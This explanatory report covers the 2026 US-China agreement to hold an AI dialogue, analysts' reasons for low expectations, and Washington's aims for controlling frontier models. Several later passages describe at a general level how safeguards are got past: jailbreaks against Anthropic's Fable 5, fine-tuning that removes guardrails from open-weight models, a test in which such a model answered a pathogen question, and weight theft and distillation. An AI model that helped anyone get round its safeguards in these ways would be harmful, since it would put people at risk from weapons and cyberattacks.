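# US and Chinese Priorities in the 2026 AI Dialogue Agreement

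## What Trump and Xi agreed on AI in May 2026

The United States and China are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence (AI). Donald Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by a US president since 2017. In Beijing, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI (the "AI dialogue"). When Trump flew home, the two leaders had signed nothing about the dialogue, and it had no agenda, date or list of participants.

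The public record of the agreement consists almost entirely of spoken remarks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave two interviews, Trump talked to Fox News and to reporters on his plane, and a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry answered one question in two sentences. There is no signed text, so the wording of these remarks matters, and the two sides described different purposes. Bessent wanted to keep powerful AI models out of the wrong hands, while the spokesperson talked about developing AI and governing it better.

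### From a press report to the summit

On 6 May, a week before Trump's arrival, the Wall Street Journal broke the news that the White House and the Chinese government were considering official discussions on AI and might put the subject on the summit agenda. Bessent was leading for the Americans and Beijing had not yet named a counterpart, according to Reuters' *US China weigh launch of official discussions on AI*. Reuters could not immediately verify the Journal's account.

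Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit* reports that China's vice finance minister, Liao Min, had taken part in discussions about setting up a channel. Liu Pengyu, the spokesperson of the Chinese embassy in Washington, said China was ready to communicate about reducing AI risks. The possible subjects were AI models behaving unexpectedly, autonomous military systems, and the misuse of powerful open-source tools by non-state actors, such as criminal gangs and terrorist organisations. The Journal's list came from unnamed people familiar with the discussions. Neither Bessent, Trump nor the Chinese spokesperson gave so full a list on the record during or after the summit.

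The Journal was reporting on official talks, which diplomats call Track 1, where participants speak for their governments and can commit them. Unofficial talks, or Track 2, bring together academics, company staff and former officials, who can try out ideas more freely but cannot commit any government. Unofficial talks on AI were already under way in the spring of 2026. According to Digital Watch, Craig Mundie, a former research executive at Microsoft, had been meeting people from Tsinghua University and the big Chinese AI companies to discuss the safety of the most advanced models and "strategic stability". The two governments had held no official talks on AI since a single meeting in Geneva in May 2024. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* calls this gap a two-year freeze.

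On 10 May US officials previewed the trip for reporters and confirmed part of the Journal's story. *Trump and China's Xi set for talks spanning Iran, nuclear, trade* (Hunnicutt and Bose, 2026) quoted one official who wanted to use the leaders' meeting "to see if we should establish a channel of communication" on AI, and who said its form was "yet to be determined". The officials were increasingly concerned about advanced models under development in China and wanted to avoid conflicts arising from the use of such models. Four days later Bessent described a concern about third parties rather than China itself, which is an easier problem to ask a rival government to help with.

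Chinese officials spoke in general terms. Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington, said in an interview before the summit that the two sides should run a "race to the top" on safety and "check brakes before setting off". AI Safety in China read his words as leaving room for a wider range of safety issues than Bessent would name. Shortly before Trump landed, Fudan University noted that neither government had published a full agenda, but it expected AI to be on the agenda.

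### What Bessent and Trump said in Beijing

After the leaders' first session, on the afternoon of Thursday 14 May, Beijing time, Bessent told the American business channel CNBC that the two "A.I. superpowers" were going to start talking (transcript in CNBC, 2026). They would discuss guardrails, officials' loose term for limits or safety practices for AI. They would also "set up a protocol" on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models".

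He meant the most capable models. He had just named Mythos, a system from the US company Anthropic that is unusually good at finding security holes in software, and he expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google within months. A frontier model is one at or near the most capable level of its time. Carnegie Endowment (2026) gave Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as examples for May 2026, and pointed out that they had already found software flaws that experts had missed for decades.

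How a company can keep such a model from a criminal group depends on how it releases the model. A company that runs the model on its own computers can refuse a customer, but if it releases an open-weight model, meaning it publishes the trained parameters, anyone with enough computing power can run and alter it. Bessent was concerned about both kinds. In an interview in Paris on 19 May, reported by Reuters (Lawder, 2026), he cited Mythos, which Anthropic had not published, and the tools of DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for open-weight models. He did not explain how one protocol would deal with both.

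Bessent told CNBC that the United States could have full discussions with the Chinese on AI "because we are in the lead", and he doubted that the same discussions would be taking place if China were as far ahead. Washington would therefore put "U.S. values" and American best practices into the effort "and then roll those out to the world". Nothing that happened in May could confirm or refute his claim about what China would do if it were ahead, but the American lead doesn't explain the timing of the talks well. American companies also led in 2025, when the two governments held no official talks on AI. The appearance of Mythos explains the timing better. After Anthropic announced the cyber risk the model might pose, US officials said they would explore a new channel, according to *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi*, a Bloomberg report in The Star.

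Trump sounded less sure than his Treasury Secretary. Bret Baier of Fox News interviewed him in Beijing on the morning of 15 May, and the interview aired that evening, US time. Baier asked whether the two countries had agreed on any guardrails. According to Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026) of the interview, Trump replied that they had talked about it, then turned to how far ahead the United States was. When Baier asked again, Trump said there could be some agreement, but that the two countries were competing and that putting on guardrails while competing "really doesn't work that way too much". He ended the same answer by saying "we want to have some guardrails".

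Here the president had stated the main objection to his own initiative, that rivals have little reason to accept limits, but had not answered it. He was more hopeful on the flight home. Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026) records him telling reporters on Air Force One that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails", and a little later, "We're going to work together." A reporter asked what kind of guardrails. "The standard guardrails that we talk about all the time," Trump answered. When the reporter suggested biological, nuclear and cyber risks, he replied, "could be". Asked whether he and Xi had discussed those risks specifically, Trump said they had discussed almost everything except reducing tariffs.

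This is weak evidence that the two sides agreed on a scope. Only the journalist named specific risks in the exchange. Trump also contradicted himself about the conversation. On the same flight, he said that Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip his administration had cleared for limited sale to China, "didn't come up" with Xi, and moments later said that it had. No standard set of guardrails existed for him to refer to. The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* pointed out that the two governments had never agreed on the record what guardrails would cover.

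### What the White House left out and what Beijing confirmed

The White House appears to have published no text on the AI dialogue in May. One of two obvious occasions to do so was its readout of the first day's meeting. A readout is a government's published summary of a meeting, and each side chooses what to include. Michigan Public's *Cordial Trump-Xi meeting is a 'good sign,' says longtime U.S. diplomat* (2026) contrasted the Chinese account, which included Xi's warning about Taiwan, with the American one, which emphasized trade and the war in Iran. Fox News quoted the White House version on economic cooperation, Chinese investment, fentanyl and Iran.

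The second occasion was the list of the summit's results, The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 17 May, which does not mention AI. The sheet is otherwise quite specific. It lists an initial Chinese order for 200 Boeing aircraft and purchases of at least $17 billion a year in American farm goods. It also announces "two new institutions", a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, and gives each a paragraph. Two days later Bessent told Lawder that the summit's most important achievements were the arrangements with Beijing on managed trade, investment and AI.

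The White House may have left AI out of its readouts simply because staff had nothing definite to write down. The omission does not show that it was disowning the talks, since American readouts leave out large subjects for many reasons. As Fox News noted, the White House left Taiwan out of its summary of the first day, yet Trump told Baier that he and Xi had talked about Taiwan "the whole night". Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* found after 19 May that the White House had still not formally announced the dialogue, and treated the remarks by Trump and Bessent as informal confirmation. The nearest thing to an official American text is the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks in an Exchange With Reporters Aboard Air Force One* (2026), which lists AI among its index terms but records the president's answers to reporters rather than a formal announcement.

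Beijing formally confirmed the agreement to hold an AI dialogue on 19 May, the day of Bessent's Paris interview. At the Foreign Ministry's regular briefing, the state broadcaster CCTV asked about reports that the two sides had discussed AI regulation and agreed on "dialogue and cooperation". According to the ministry's English text, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026* (2026), Guo called the two countries "leading AI powers" that need to "work together to promote the development and improve the governance of AI", for the sake of social progress and the common welfare of the international community. He then said the two heads of state had held constructive exchanges on AI and "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI".

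In the version from China's state news agency, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the leaders agreed to "hold" dialogue instead of launching it, and AI is to serve "the progress of human civilization". The two versions look like translations of the same spoken answer, and the differences don't matter. It is more significant that CCTV had asked about both dialogue and cooperation, and Guo confirmed an agreement only on dialogue. On cooperation, he said the two countries "need" to work together.

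Asharq Al-Awsat's *Beijing Says China, US Should Work Together to Promote AI Governance* presented Guo's answer as confirming Bessent's earlier account. Guo confirmed that there would be talks but did not repeat anything else Bessent had said, including his points about the protocol, non-state actors and the American lead.

### The two descriptions compared

The table sets what Bessent told CNBC and Lawder beside the answer that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published.

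| | Bessent, 14 and 19 May | Guo, 19 May |
|---|---|---|
| What the two sides will do | Discuss guardrails and set up a "protocol" on best practices | Launch a dialogue between the governments |
| Purpose | Keep powerful models from non-state actors | Promote the development of AI and improve its governance |
| Standing of the two countries | Two "superpowers", with China "substantially behind" | "Two leading AI powers" |
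| Source of the standards | US best practices and US values, spread to the world | Not mentioned |
| Start | Probably within four to eight weeks of 19 May | Not mentioned |

The two accounts of the talks' purpose are compatible. "Improve the governance of AI" is broad enough to include measures against criminals and terrorists, and Bessent said more than once that he did not want to stifle innovation. But he never named joint development of AI as a purpose, and Guo never mentioned control over access to models. They directly disagree about the two countries' relative standing, since Bessent described the United States as a leader bringing its own standards to the table and Guo described two powers with a shared responsibility.

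Guo's silence on non-state actors does not mean that Beijing refused to discuss them. He was a spokesperson at a daily briefing, where answers are short and keep close to an approved line, while Bessent, the minister expected to run the American side, was talking at length and off the cuff. Chinese experts did raise the matter. On 12 May, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University listed the spread of attack capabilities to non-state actors among the most pressing cross-border risks. AI Safety in China, which reported this in a survey of expert views, cautioned that those views were not government policy.

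Neither description mentions US export controls, which require a licence to sell certain advanced chips and chipmaking machines abroad or ban the sale altogether. China's government has complained about these rules for years. When CNBC's presenter asked Bessent about a reported clearance for Chinese firms to buy the H200 chip, he said this was news to him and a matter for the Commerce Department, and he did not connect it with the AI talks. Guo did not mention chips in his answer.

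### What neither government had settled

The two governments had no agenda beyond these statements of purpose. Senior US officials, speaking on background, suggested that the governments were considering recurring talks on AI risk, but The Next Web found no schedule, working group or signed text at the end of the summit.

It was also unclear who would attend. Bessent's role and Liao Min's early involvement suggested a channel between the US Treasury and China's finance ministry, but the Foreign Ministry made the Chinese announcement, and Guo named no lead ministry. The choice matters because finance officials and AI safety specialists would bring different expertise and instructions. In July, Quartz (2026) reported that China expected to spend another month on internal consultations about which officials to send, and that it preferred technical discussions to political ones.

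The expected date also slipped. Bessent's estimate of four to eight weeks from his Paris interview put the first consultation between 16 June and 14 July. AI Safety in China noted at the time that Beijing had not confirmed this estimate. By the time of the Quartz report, the consultation was expected sometime before Xi's planned visit to the United States on 24 September, but it still had no fixed date or place.

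The agreement had no identifiable legal status, and Trump and Xi had agreed only to talk. Neither government had promised to restrict a model or share a safety test, and either could have let the dialogue lapse without breaking any published commitment. Bessent spoke of a "protocol", which in treaty practice is often a binding instrument, such as the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But he said on CNBC that the two sides were still "going to set up" the protocol, and Lawder reported that its content was left to later negotiations.

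## Why officials and analysts expected little from the talks

Many of the officials and analysts who commented on the AI dialogue in May and June 2026 expected little of it. Before the summit, they were mostly guessing whether the two leaders could agree on anything about AI in two days, and afterward they asked whether talks without an agenda would ever lead to a commitment. Some were pessimistic because they thought Washington and Beijing wanted incompatible things, while others cited distrust, the AI race, or the kind of officials each side was likely to send.

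### Forecasts before the summit

The US officials who briefed reporters on 10 May set a modest aim for the talks, which is different from predicting that they would fail. One of them suggested that any discussion of AI would be preliminary, according to Semafor's *Trump trip to China to focus on Iran, AI, and trade*.

Analysts outside government were more pessimistic than officials. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wrote in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would "not negotiate in good faith on AI safety". He still wanted talks, but argued that only a narrow agenda combined with "maximum pressure" through export controls would change Beijing's calculations.

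On 12 May, Semafor reported that analysts thought Beijing was unlikely to agree to significant guardrails. It did not name the analysts and gave almost no reasoning beyond the rivalry over technology and Anthropic's refusal to give Beijing access to its Mythos model.

AFP quoted analysts with milder views in *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi Trump talks*, published by The Standard. Chen Liang, the founder of a consultancy, expected no "dramatic breakthroughs" and thought competition would stay stiff in areas such as AI chips, which touch both sides' core interests. Michael Jinghan Zeng of City University of Hong Kong thought that Trump and Xi could "commit to some rhetorical signal" as a basis for later cooperation. The outcome was close to that, since they agreed only to hold talks. Modern Diplomacy's *AI Rivalry and Distrust Limit Expectations for Trump Xi Summit* (2026),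 which drew on Reuters, also said symbolic commitments were possible but predicted that the disputes over chips and access to technology would last for years.

Forecasts for trade were also cautious. A commentator in Al Jazeera's *After Trump’s pledge to ‘open up’ China, low expectations for trade deal* expected only incremental progress on opening China's financial services to American firms. Some of the pessimism about AI probably reflected low expectations for the summit as a whole.

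### Reactions after the summit

After Bessent announced the talks, Semafor collected the views of three US senators, which did not split along party lines. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former State Department officer, was open to a dialogue but wanted to know the details. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported it because he wanted "some kind of international agreement" on AI and thought the two countries would face similar threats to their cultures. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said he did not "see the path right now". He thought the two countries were competing more than cooperating, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner, and thought intellectual property theft was likely. None of the three mentioned a clash between American and Chinese aims.

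A week after the summit, Lauryn Williams and Kuhu Badgi of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* that they saw "little indication of meaningful progress on the core disputes". US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer had said that the two sides did not discuss chip export controls, even though Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had joined the trip at the last minute. Williams and Badgi treated the presidents' next meeting, in September, as a test of whether the delegations could make progress on technology while handling trade disputes, and did not predict that the talks would fail.

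Stanford University's DigiChina project asked six specialists about the summit the same week, and their answers in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were mixed. Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology but considered the new trade and investment boards a profound achievement. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute thought that nobody could have settled the two countries' deeper disputes in two days, and that Mythos had shown the need for a real dialogue on frontier models.

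Lizzi Lee, from the same institute, was more hopeful about progress on AI. Beijing worries that American companies will build powerful hacking tools, deny China access to them, and leave Chinese telecoms and logistics networks exposed. Lee concluded that China had "a real incentive" to support a protocol on misuse, cyber escalation and crisis communication. AI Safety in China reported that Chinese experts were also cautiously optimistic.

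In *When Guardrails Become the Stakes*, published by the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy, technology policy professor Mark Esposito argued that the talks were unlikely to produce binding commitments in the near term because the two governments were not negotiating about the same problem.

### The argument from different priorities

Several forecasters shared parts of a larger argument built around Esposito's point. None of them set it out in full, but their statements fit together as four premises:

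1. Washington wants control over powerful AI models and wants to stop non-state actors from misusing them.
2. Beijing wants cooperation on developing AI and an end to US restrictions on chips.
3. Neither government will give the other what it wants.
4. Without such an exchange, the talks will yield nothing of substance.

The sceptical forecast depends on all four premises. Different aims alone don't prevent a deal, because a government that wants chips could in principle offer safety commitments to one that wants them. Premise 3 rules out that exchange. Premise 4 rules out agreements that need no exchange, such as an emergency phone line that both sides want for its own sake.

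Premise 4 also depends on what counts as substance, and the forecasters used different standards. Esposito wrote about binding commitments. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University set a much lower standard, saying in News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, that the leaders needed only to signal that Americans and Chinese could continue to cooperate on AI.

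Esposito came closest to making the whole argument, but he qualified it. He wrote that the United States, "at least rhetorically", frames guardrails around catastrophic misuse, such as AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction, while China mainly wants to close a gap in capability. For this he relied on McGuire, who had argued that China's AI priorities come mainly from fear of falling further behind the United States, not from fear of non-state actors. But Esposito also thought both countries had an interest in keeping dangerous models from non-state actors, and he saw it as a change that both governments now treated AI as a proper subject for diplomacy. He predicted no binding commitments soon, but he did not predict that the talks would achieve nothing.

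McGuire went further on premise 3. He called China's willingness to make and keep robust safety commitments "low", and he wanted Washington to keep the chip controls that Beijing wanted it to lift. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* does quote him as favouring agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". But he did not accept premise 4, because he expected pressure, rather than a concession on chips, to make Beijing bargain seriously.

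The New York Times report said that "diverging priorities" had "dogged efforts at cooperation from the start". Its main example was the Geneva talks of May 2024, where US officials wanted to discuss the misuse of AI, including by China, but Chinese officials turned to export controls. The report also said that American scholars have tended to discuss existential risks, such as AI-designed pathogens or accidental nuclear war, while Chinese researchers and officials have more often raised social stability and state security, including chatbots whose answers challenge the country's internet controls. A concession on chips would not settle that disagreement. Ding thought cooperation was even harder without a shared view of "what problem we're trying to tackle".

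1news.az's *US, China and artificial intelligence*, a summary of an article in The Economist, reports that Chinese representatives in Geneva refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted its restrictions on advanced chips. If Beijing took the same position in 2026, an American refusal to lift them would stall the talks.

The table shows how far each forecaster's published statements support each premise.

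| | 1. Washington wants control | 2. Beijing wants development and chips | 3. Neither will give way | 4. No exchange, no substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esposito, Institute for Peace & Diplomacy | Yes, at least in its rhetoric | Yes, to close the capability gap | Not stated | Partly: no binding commitments soon, but some value in talking |
| McGuire | Yes | Yes | Yes: Beijing won't commit, and Washington should keep its chip controls | No: pressure can work instead |
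| Modern Diplomacy | Partly: it wants to limit Chinese access to advanced AI | Yes, on chips | Partly: each fears that cooperation would weaken it | Not stated |
| News Times | Yes, citing 2024 | Yes, on chips, citing 2024 | Not stated | No, in Ding's view |
| Unnamed analysts, Semafor | Not stated | Not stated | Only for Beijing | Not stated |
| Williams and Badgi, CSIS | Both governments face security threats from advanced models | Both governments want the best commercial models | Not stated | Not stated |

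Other commentators rejected premise 4. A week before the summit, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, argued that the two sides should first build a common understanding of AI's risks and opportunities rather than try to negotiate specific outcomes. The Brookings article similarly criticised McGuire for treating the dialogue like an arms control negotiation. If they are right, the talks could be useful without any exchange of concessions. However, both articles say more about how the talks should run than about whether the two governments would run them that way.

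The journalist Sebastian Mallaby disputed premise 3. He argued that Washington should consider loosening export controls in return for a safety pact, and Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue* quotes him as saying that the controls are not "something we could never compromise on". MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) questioned premise 2. It suggested that chips were absent from the summit partly because relief from the controls became less urgent for Beijing as China grew more self-sufficient.

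Both sceptics and optimists cited the failed Geneva meeting, but they explained the failure differently. According to McGuire, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss shared risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats to complain about chips. A columnist in Townhall (2026) thought the meeting produced nothing because Washington had no leverage then, but that it had some now. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* cites four people who were there, who said the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. One failed meeting is weak evidence for any of these explanations. The Carnegie Endowment called scepticism about official dialogue "appropriate" but still thought the administration was right to put AI on the agenda.

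### Other grounds for low expectations

Many of the reasons for pessimism, including distrust and the difficulty of checking compliance, had nothing to do with what each side wanted from the talks. A concession on chips might resolve a clash of priorities, but it would do little about these other problems.

The distrust was mutual. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, who has taken part in many unofficial discussions with Americans, told the New York Times that many Chinese scholars, especially those in security and defence, doubted American intentions. They saw Trump's loosening of domestic AI rules as proof that safety talks were a trap to slow China down. Jiang himself favoured engagement. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment said in the Economist article that the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century have made Chinese officials suspicious of agreements with a technologically stronger partner.

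Many American scholars and officials believe that China is secretly racing towards superintelligence, AI that exceeds human abilities, although Chinese scholars deny that this is a focus. Ryan Fedasiuk, another former Biden administration official, thought China's statements on AI safety were largely for show. Other sceptics cited China's poor record of keeping promises, such as those in the 2015 cybersecurity agreement. The think tank CNAS (2026) accepted that this record was a reason for vigilance but thought the United States could still use diplomacy to deter a rival, by explaining how it would respond to specific actions.

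Blumenthal feared intellectual property theft because the White House had accused Chinese companies in April of "industrial-scale" copying of American models through distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Beijing rejected the accusation. Blumenthal did not explain how talks between officials would lead to theft. The most likely route is technical exchange, since specialists comparing how they test models for dangerous abilities may reveal something about how the models work. Talks about an emergency phone line would carry much less risk.

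Competition over AI was another reason to expect little. The New York Times reported that many policymakers in both countries feared that limits on AI would let the other country pull ahead, and Trump said much the same to Fox News. This obstacle is greatest when both governments have the same goal, which is to lead. Williams and Badgi wrote that each government wants the best models but also faces the threats those models create. On their account, the conflict lies within each government's aims as much as between Washington and Beijing.

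Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* pointed out that neither country could easily call for restraint in cyber operations while both were testing what frontier models could do in an attack. The US National Security Agency was already trying out Mythos. In November 2025 Anthropic had accused Beijing of using its Claude model to automate parts of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations.

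Bessent's explanation that Washington could talk "because we are in the lead" worried some analysts too. ORF Middle East's *Chips Without Architecture* observed that his reasoning tied cooperation to the two countries' relative positions. Esposito added that safety talks look like delaying tactics to a country that believes it is falling behind. The size of the lead was disputed. Washington put DeepSeek's latest model about eight months behind the best American ones, while Stanford researchers, whom Esposito cited, had concluded that the performance gap had effectively closed. Even eight months is a short lead on which to base talks that might run for years.

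Esposito treated verification as a separate problem. Inspectors cannot count AI capabilities the way they could count nuclear weapons, and he expected an unverifiable agreement to struggle under strategic pressure. He was unsure whether AI talks would follow the path of early nuclear arms control, which eventually led to treaties, or the long discussions on cyber norms, which produced a shared vocabulary but no agreed limits. His objection applies mainly to limits on what each country may build, since a promise to warn the other side of an accident needs less checking.

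The United States and China lacked a complete shared vocabulary for AI. Participants in long-running unofficial discussions between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University wrote a glossary of terms, but according to Kyle Chan of Brookings they could not agree on the meaning of "loss of control". During the Cold War, by contrast, Washington and Moscow knew they were trying to prevent the unauthorised or mistaken use of a nuclear weapon.

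Domestic politics made cooperation risky even for its supporters. Senator Bernie Sanders brought Chinese and American researchers together in Washington to discuss AI risks. Bessent, who announced official talks on the same subject a few weeks later, criticised him for "inviting foreign nationals" to advise Americans on AI regulation.

Finally, some observers doubted that the delegations would have enough expertise in AI. Beijing had proposed a channel led by Bessent and Vice Finance Minister Liao Min. Laurie Chen of Reuters reported on 13 May that expectations were low because neither man's ministry specialises in AI, and because the Trump administration had only recently become interested in vetting advanced models for safety. Melanie Hart of the Atlantic Council, a former State Department official, told Axios that Beijing had used the Biden-era meetings mainly to gather information about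 the United States, and had often sent foreign ministry staff without technical expertise. She said she would judge the new talks by whether China sent technical experts. This was one of the easier obstacles to remove, since either government could send specialists without conceding anything on chips or models.

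## Washington's aim of controlling powerful models and who can use them

The sceptical argument starts from the premise that Washington wants to control powerful AI models. In 2026 US officials had three such aims: keeping capable models from non-state actors, keeping the best American models from China, and overseeing what American developers released. They raised the first aim with Beijing but pursued the other two mostly on their own, sometimes in ways that made the talks harder.

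### What US officials asked Beijing for

Bessent's proposed protocol in May was about non-state actors, but by September he had widened the subject. Shortly before he met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, he said Washington was open to discussing "shared risks" and expected the talks to cover "both open and closed weight models", as Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*. A closed model's weights, or trained parameters, stay with the developer.

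At the meeting on 20 September, Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, also cited a Nikkei report that the Americans planned to discuss cyberattacks directed by AI and the misuse of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

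These requests are more modest than the word "control" suggests. A government that promises to report a serious incident can still let its companies build and publish whatever they like. The request to the laboratories comes closest to the protocol Bessent described in May, because a company that learns how criminals misused a rival's model can watch for the same method. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that by November Bessent also expected the two sides to compare how they test models before release.

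No American official in these accounts asks Beijing to accept that China should go without American models. Washington pursued that aim through export controls and threats of sanctions. The Americans also did not offer Beijing any say in how they supervised their own developers. Premise 1 is therefore true of US policy as a whole, but the Americans negotiated only over the part of it that China had least reason to resist. Even McGuire, who doubted that China would keep safety commitments, wrote that a biological weapon that a non-state actor made using AI could be catastrophic for both countries, according to an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News.

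### Why the aim became urgent in spring 2026

For more than a year the Trump administration had denounced the regulation of new AI models. Axios reported that by the time of the Beijing summit, the White House had spent a month arguing over how to regulate their release. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April had changed the debate.

A software flaw that the maker doesn't know about gives attackers a way in until someone fixes it. Finding such flaws used to take skilled people a lot of time. Mythos could find them in large numbers, which helps whoever uses it first, whether defender or attacker. Anthropic withheld the model from public release for that reason. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner for the Center for American Progress, traces the administration's June executive order on AI back to the April announcement.

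Mythos alarmed banks in particular, which helps explain why a Treasury Secretary took charge of the subject. The June order put the Treasury at the head of a new clearinghouse for AI-related cyber threats. In *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, CSIS took this as a sign of the importance the government placed on protecting the financial sector and as recognition of Bessent's work in the preceding months, when he had approached industry and AI developers about possible threats. CSIS also noted that the departments with most of the government's cyber expertise, including Defense and Homeland Security, received only consulting roles. Bessent's focus on criminals and terrorists in May fits this background, because banks have to worry about anyone who can break into their systems, whether or not a government sent them.

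The administration was also worried about China. In April a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic staff for access to Mythos at a closed meeting in Singapore, an unofficial (Track 2) dialogue hosted by the Carnegie Endowment. Anthropic refused. The request alarmed officials at the White House National Security Council, and US officials told the New York Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved it, according to Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*. That is the officials' inference, and a think tank might also ask for such access on its own initiative.

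The Chinese think tank's request worried Washington because the Chinese state might have been behind it, so it has little to do with non-state actors in Bessent's sense. The request also gave Beijing a reason to want talks. Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, described a government that promoted open AI to the world while privately fearing a closed American model it could not use. Part of Beijing's worry was the restriction that Washington wanted to keep.

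### How a non-state actor could get a capable model

A criminal group could get a capable model in at least four ways, and different people would have to stop it in each case, but Bessent spoke as if one protocol could keep models from non-state actors.

By stealing the weights, the group would get the whole model, free of the developer's monitoring. When customers use a model over the internet, the weights never leave the developer's servers, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Preventing theft is therefore up to the developer and the cloud companies that house those servers, which can secure their computers and vet their staff. Washington can set security standards for companies on its own territory without Beijing's permission, although a Chinese warning about a planned theft would be useful. The group would also need a great deal of computing power to run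 a stolen frontier model, which rules out many small gangs.

Opening a paid account is much easier. The customer then has to get past the model's safeguards with a jailbreak, a technique that makes a model answer requests it should refuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company defended Fable 5, a powerful model it had released to the public. Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. But Anthropic expected someone eventually would, and thought no developer could yet make a model fully resistant. It therefore kept customers' data for 30 days to detect attacks and shut them down.

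Only the company running the model can do this kind of monitoring, but it is less able to identify its customers. US companies officially bar users in China, yet Chinese researchers reach American models through proxy servers abroad, as Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University notes in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026). A protocol on best practices could help here. Chinese companies also sell access to models on their own servers, and a gang banned by one company can try another in either country.

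Distillation doesn't require a break-in either, but it takes a very large number of questions to the original model and enough computing power to train the copy, so a rival company is more likely to use it than a gang. The White House memorandum behind April's accusation against China, "Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models", also called on government agencies and AI companies to share more intelligence and coordinate their defences, according to Fudan University.

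Bessent repeated the charge on 21 July. According to MeriTalk, he told Fox Business that the administration supported open-source models but not "IP theft", that it could sanction foreign companies for it, and that "watermarks" of American models had turned up in many Chinese ones. Such a watermark would show that a Chinese model had learned from American output. It would not by itself prove a deliberate campaign, because developers train models on the public internet, which is full of text written by American models.

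The American developer can make distillation harder by spotting accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions. The Treasury can punish a foreign company afterwards. Beijing could forbid its companies from doing it, but it denies the practice and so is unlikely to promise to end it. A non-state actor would benefit mainly indirectly, if a company copied a closed model's abilities and then published the copy's weights.

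### Why a rule on open-weight models would fall mainly on Chinese companies

Open-weight models are the easiest to obtain because anyone can download them. Nobody can recall them afterwards, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). Users can also bypass the safeguards by fine-tuning a model, which means training it a little further on examples of their own. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that this sometimes takes only minutes. He cites a test in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus in a laboratory to start a pandemic, and the model answered. The test shows that the model no longer refused such requests, but not that a beginner could have produced the virus by following the answer.

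The developer can close this route completely only by withholding the weights, and its government can order it to do so. The options after publication are weaker. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. MacCarthy names Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as possible chokepoints. He also quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who objects that the weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop law-abiding companies while bad actors downloaded the model abroad.

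Removing a model from the big American sites would deter many casual users, and few criminals have the hardware to run a very large model without renting it. But a determined group would still need only one copy of the model and one host willing to run it. MacCarthy accepts that American law is hard to enforce against hosts and companies in other countries, so he wants China's cooperation.

China matters even more because its developers made the best open-weight models of 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measurements put it within one generation of the American frontier. American companies publish weights too, and Meta planned to do so with a version of its Muse Spark model. But the American models that worried Bessent most, such as Mythos, were already closed.

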